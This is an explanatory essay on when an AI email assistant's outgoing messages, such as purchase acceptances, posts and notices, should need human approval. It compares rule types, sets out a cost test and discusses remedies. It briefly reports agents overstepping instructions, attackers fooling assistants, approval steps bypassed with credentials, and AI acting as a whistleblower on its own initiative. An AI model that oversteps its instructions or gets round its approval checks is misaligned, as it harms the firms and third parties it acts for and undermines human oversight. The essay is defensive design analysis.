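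In automatic modes, a model does most of the reviewing, so boredom doesn't weaken the review. But the review that Anthropic describes for Claude in Chrome looks for problems such as stolen data and injected instructions, and a message in which the assistant accepts an offer in good faith contains neither.

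## Which outputs should need permission?

A reviewer can stop a bad acceptance only if somebody has decided that acceptances need review. Developers and researchers have proposed or practised several ways to decide which outputs need permission. An output might need it because it goes through a tool, because of its effects, or because of the kind of speech act it performs. Alternatively, the developer might train the agent well and let it judge for itself.

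### By channel

The simplest rule is to require permission for every tool call but not for replies. Software can enforce this without interpreting the message, so even a clever model can't bypass it with persuasive wording. Claude Code worked roughly like this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a model, rather than the user, would review most actions.

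Most tool calls, however, are harmless. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million calls that 0.8% appeared irreversible, with emailing a customer as its example. At that rate, a person approving every call would review about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. The irreversible share is surely higher for a mail assistant, since programming made up almost half of the sample. Still, the instructions in *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when models stop an agent to consult someone, conflict with the channel rule. Under them, a model shouldn't consult a person just because the agent is about to commit an action. The action must also be risky in some way, such as being costly, destructive or external.

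The channel rule also misses the $900 quote that the assistant gives in a website chat, because no tool runs.

### By effect

A rule based on effects requires permission for outputs that are irreversible, costly or likely to affect third parties. It is appealing because people care about what happens, regardless of which tool caused it.

OpenAI defends a version of this rule in the October 2025 *Model Spec*, which tells agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, the agent should offer to archive them instead. Where such a substitute exists, it is better than asking for permission, because a mistake then does little harm. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves enough information to undo an agent's changes to its own files. The system can't undo sent emails or published messages, so the paper recommends human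 approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes. The examples in the last column are from the rental firm, not the paper.

| Class | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Reading the morning's mail |
| Restorable | Act, then tell the user | Saving a draft |
| Compensable at a known cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a lorry with a small cancellation fee |
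| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Changing who can open the firm's accounts |
| Irreversible | Never act without a person | Emailing a customer |

They count deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it later, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. This is sensible, but it puts the delivery notice and the $4,800 acceptance in the same class.

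Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded agent runs to see how often it would interrupt people. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have paused 1,904 of the agents' 8,761 calls, far fewer than a strict channel rule would. But a cruder rule that paused everything except reading would have paused 1,895, so nearly all of the reduction came from letting agents read freely.

The more careful rule paused the harmful action in all 29 runs where the researchers could identify one, while the cruder rule paused it in 18. The extra 11 all came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. A third rule, which covered only the most severe actions, needed just 1,087 approvals but caught 9 of the 29.

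People also disagree about what counts as irreversible. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the ratings matched those already in the pair's own registry. Most of the others were stricter. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers mark each action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a model judges the "maybe" actions. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so if an agent sends email by clicking "Send", the model decides whether the owner sees the email first.

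Reach is another possible measure. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which is about software that repairs failing servers, gives each action this score:

RC = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is how much of the system the action could affect, B_max is the largest B among the actions being considered, and r is how easily someone could undo the action, from 0 to 1. An action that scores below 0.6 goes to a person. Restarting a server has an r of 0.1, so the agent can do it automatically only if B is at most 44% of B_max.

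This may work for servers, but it would go wrong for email if we measured reach by the number of readers. Suppose the assistant is considering a public post with 1,000 readers and an email to one supplier with the $4,800 acceptance. Even with an r of 0, the email scores 0.999, so it would go out automatically.

### By kind of speech act

The firm could instead require permission for commitments, accusations, applications and instructions, wherever they appear. The acceptance needs a check because it commits the firm to paying, whether the agent sends it in an email, a web form or a plain reply. Of the rules, only this one would naturally cover the $900 quote and could be applied by software outside the agent. It would also have covered the false murder tip and the visa applications.

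No large developer appears to have published a full rule of this kind, but parts of one exist. ChatGPT's browser is supposed to ask before making a commitment. In OpenAI's example of the $1 car, an offer in a plain reply counts as a violation. Anthropic restricts one type of accusation by telling Claude not to help people make defamatory claims about real people.

The act can be hard to recognise, since a phrase like "That works for us" may close a deal. The rule also applies regardless of size, so an agreement to buy a $5 box of screws would need permission just like the $4,800 purchase. Nor does it cover harm from other kinds of speech, such as the unwanted thank-you email to Rob Pike or a misleading sales pitch.

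### By the agent's own judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, makes the best case for relying on the agent. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Claude is meant to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented.

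They also worry about what a model learns from a rigid rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Similarly, an assistant that had to ask about every email might learn that asking is what matters, whether or not the email is any good.

Judgement is the only approach that could catch every kind of bad message, including a false deadline in a reply to the owner. But Askell and colleagues admit it is less predictable and harder to evaluate than a rule. They think rules make most sense when errors are severe, when the model's judgement may not be robust, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate it, as a supplier who wants to sell $4,800 of goods does. Askell and colleagues also accept outside controls, since they tell Claude that it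 isn't the only safeguard and can rely on companies to have their own.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* centres on a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. This gives the model less freedom to decide what it should do, but OpenAI still expects agents to fill in details that nobody specified, so it also has to rely on their judgement.

Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional trusted to work without a checklist. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that the comparison gives Claude a professional's credibility without the accountability that makes professionals trustworthy. The objection is partly fair, since the assistant has nothing to lose if it keeps accepting bad prices.

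The evidence on agents' judgement is mixed. In one demanding test, agents overstepped their instructions in about a fifth of the runs, and more reasoning didn't help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

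Developers can also have an agent consult a person whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). But this check only catches mistakes made with low confidence, so it may miss a price that an assistant has misread.

### Where the rules disagree

The table shows whether each of the six outputs would need the owner's permission. The last column is a guess about a well-trained agent.

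| Output | By channel | By effect | By speech act | By the agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summary for the owner | No | No | No | No |
| (b) Acceptance saved as a draft | Yes | No | No | No |
| (c) Delivery notice | Yes | Yes | Only if it promises | Probably not |
| (d) Acceptance of $4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the owner's instructions |
| (e) Post about a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
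| (f) Request to cancel an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

Nobody wants the owner to have to approve the summary. Every rule applied from outside the agent requires permission for the acceptance, the post and the cancellation. The draft clearly needs no approval either, as long as no second agent sends what is in the drafts folder.

The delivery notice is a harder case. It goes to an outsider, nobody can unsend it, and a wrong date could leave a crew waiting all day. But the firm may send 40 such notices a day, and nearly all of them will be right. The owner needs to compare the harm a mistake could do with the time and effort that checking would take.

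### A simple cost test

Let p be the chance that a message is wrong, H the harm if it is, c the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and k the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is p × H. With review, the firm pays k and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is k + p × H × (1 − c). Review is therefore worthwhile when

p × H × c > k

Suppose that one message in a hundred is wrong, the owner catches 80% of errors, and a review takes $2 of the owner's time.

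| Message | Harm if wrong | Expected saving from review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery notice | $50 | $0.40 | No |
| Acceptance | $4,800 | $38.40 | Yes |

Reviewing 40 delivery notices a day would cost $80 and save $16. The estimated saving from reviewing the acceptance assumes that the goods are worthless to the firm if the purchase was a mistake. If the firm could resell them for half the price, the saving would be $19.20, still well above the $2 cost of the review. Under these assumptions, review pays for itself when a mistake would cost more than $250.

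The 80% is the least realistic of these figures. To measure how many errors people catch, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a programming task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Saving on the $4,800 acceptance | Smallest harm worth a $2 review |
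|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 80% | $38.40 | $250 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $6.53 | About $1,470 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | $2.40 | $4,000 |

The owner would probably do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had no money at stake. A price in an email is also easier to understand than a computer command. The acceptance is worth reviewing at every rate in the table, but only barely at the lowest.

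Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and it didn't get worse in long sessions. But Anthropic sells this product, and a model that recognises dangerous commands may not recognise a bad deal. Still, if a model could catch even half of the errors in outgoing mail at one cent per message, it would save 25 cents on each delivery notice. It would be worth running on every message, provided it didn't hold up too many good ones. The owner could then read only the messages where a mistake would be expensive.

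### Where the test fails

The owner doesn't know p, but only needs to know whether it is above the level at which review breaks even. With the original figures, that level is 1 in 20 for the delivery notice and about 1 in 1,900 for the acceptance. If the owner checks 300 delivery notices and finds no mistakes, the true rate is very likely below 1%, so it is reasonable to stop checking each one. To show in the same way that acceptances go wrong less than once in 1,900 times, the owner would have to check more than 5,700 and find no mistakes. A small firm will never have that many, so it should keep reviewing acceptances.

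But a good record doesn't protect the firm from an attacker. Someone who finds a wording that fools the assistant can raise p from almost zero to almost one, and can use the same wording again.

The test also goes wrong when the person who pays for the review isn't the one harmed by the mistake. Suppose a false post would cost the rival $20,000, but the owner thinks there is a 1% chance of having to pay for it. To the owner, the harm looks like $200 and the saving from review is $1.60, so the post goes out unread. If the owner counts the rival's full loss, the saving is $160. H should therefore include everyone's losses, but a firm has little reason to include them unless the law or the agent's developer requires it.

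Finally, the test treats messages one at a time. If the firm's calendar is wrong, 200 delivery notices may all be wrong together, at a total cost of $10,000. With the same 1% chance of error and 80% catch rate, checking a single notice before the batch goes out saves an expected $80. Askell and colleagues similarly tell Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending it the same message, so that its answer is more like a policy than a single choice. Some harms build up gradually. AI comments can ruin a forum together even though no single comment does, and it would be hard to put a dollar figure on the harm from one sales email in a series that wears a customer down.

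### Matching the remedy to the problem

Approval is only one of the available controls, and often not the best.

| Remedy | Problem it suits | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Rare and expensive commitments, public accusations | Errors that the reviewer misses |
| Delayed sending | Mistakes that somebody notices quickly | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
| Fixed recipients | Leaks, messages to strangers | A bad deal with a regular supplier |
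| Limits on volume | Spam, repeated errors, mass persuasion | One damaging message |
| Set wording for commitments | Accidental promises, prices hidden in sentences | A poor choice within the limits |
| Disclosure that an AI is writing | Recipients who assume that a person has checked | False statements |

An approval should cover exactly what the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) ties each approval to the evidence the reviewer saw, the rules in force and the steps the agent will take. It also notes that an approval step is useless if the agent has a password that lets it act without approval. If the rental firm's assistant needs approval to send mail, it shouldn't also be able to log in to the firm's webmail.

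A payment's recipient matters as much as its amount. In an example from *PROVISO* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to one account, and the agent proposes sending the money to another. The amount matches the invoice, so a reviewer who checks only the amount will approve the payment. The approval screen should show which details came from the owner and which came from somebody else's document.

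People seem to pay more attention when they review a plan than when they review individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of this difference may be because a plan contains more to disagree with. Approving a plan also takes less time than approving each of its steps. In OpenAI's example, an agent about to book a business trip to London states the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget, and asks for approval once. The rental firm's assistant could similarly begin the day by listing the quotes it intends to accept.

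Delaying a message leaves time to cancel it. If an agent's acceptances are held for an hour before they are sent, an owner who finds a cheaper supplier in that time can still stop them. Firms could also agree in advance that either side may cancel an agent's order within a day. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that parties could base contracts on such rollbacks, but notes that having to assess the rollback requests could take a lot of work.

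Set wording makes commitments easier to recognise. The assistant could accept quotes only through a form with a price field that software can check. Every other email would state that it can't commit the firm to a purchase.

Disclosure also helps, because if the email says that an AI wrote it, the supplier may phone before loading $4,800 of goods. Anthropic tells Claude never to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, but a supplier who assumes that a person wrote the email won't think to ask. Disclosure doesn't excuse the firm's careless mistakes, and it won't help much once most business mail carries the same notice.

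The rental firm could reasonably let the assistant write summaries and drafts freely. The assistant could also send delivery notices without approval, but only to customers with a booking and with the date copied from the calendar. The owner could check these notices occasionally. The assistant could accept quotes below $250 by itself and ask about larger ones. A person should read every public post about a named business. For cancellations, the assistant could copy the order number from the firm's records, and the supplier could send a confirmation before acting.

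### What permission costs

Waiting for approval can cost more than it saves. Suppose the supplier's quote includes a $300 discount that ends at noon, and there is a one in five chance that the owner won't see the request in time. The delay then costs an extra $60 on average, more than the $38.40 that review saves. A budget approved in advance avoids this. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes, but they may already have been more productive, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from fewer interruptions.

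Careless approval is harder to fix. Asking less often should help, but the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps they trusted the software or didn't understand the commands. A firm could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a fake bad message, which the software would block if anyone approved it. If reviewers rarely catch these messages, the firm should rely on limits and fixed forms instead of adding more approval prompts.

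Review can also intrude on the privacy of people who write to the firm. A customer explaining a late payment may tell the assistant about an illness or a debt, expecting that only the firm will see it. Approval by the owner adds little intrusion, because the owner can normally read the firm's mail anyway, but review by an outside company adds more. To approve the acceptance of a supplier's offer, a reviewer may need to see only the supplier, the goods and the price, and software can hide the rest. But a veiled threat is recognisable only from the earlier conversation, so a reviewer who sees less will miss more threats. There is little evidence on how customers feel about this trade-off between privacy and detection.

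The most serious drawback of requiring permission is that it can block messages that should be sent. A rule that holds back accusations also holds back true ones. If an employee asks the assistant to report an unsafe machine to an inspector and the owner has to approve the message, the owner can block the report. Approval should come from the person who wants to make the accusation. An employer that controls the assistant may not allow this, so employees also need a way to complain that doesn't go through the firm's software.

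It is less clear what an agent should do when it discovers wrongdoing itself and its user doesn't want to report it. OpenAI forbids its models to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative, though the company may refer serious threats to the police after a person reviews them. Askell and colleagues consider an agent that finds evidence of a fraud harming thousands of people. They want it to raise concerns or refuse to continue, and to reserve independent action for cases with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes. The agent may lack context, it can't always check what it has seen, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke a false report. Copies of the same model could also make the same mistake in many conversations.

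These are good reasons for caution at present, and the false tip in Philadelphia shows that the risk of a bad report is real. But if the user is committing the fraud, telling the user won't protect the victims, and refusing to help may only slow the fraud down. Some frauds that an agent could have exposed will therefore continue. As a possible compromise, the agent could alert someone independent of the user, such as a compliance officer, who can investigate before accusing anyone. A large company may have such a person, but a small rental firm probably doesn't.
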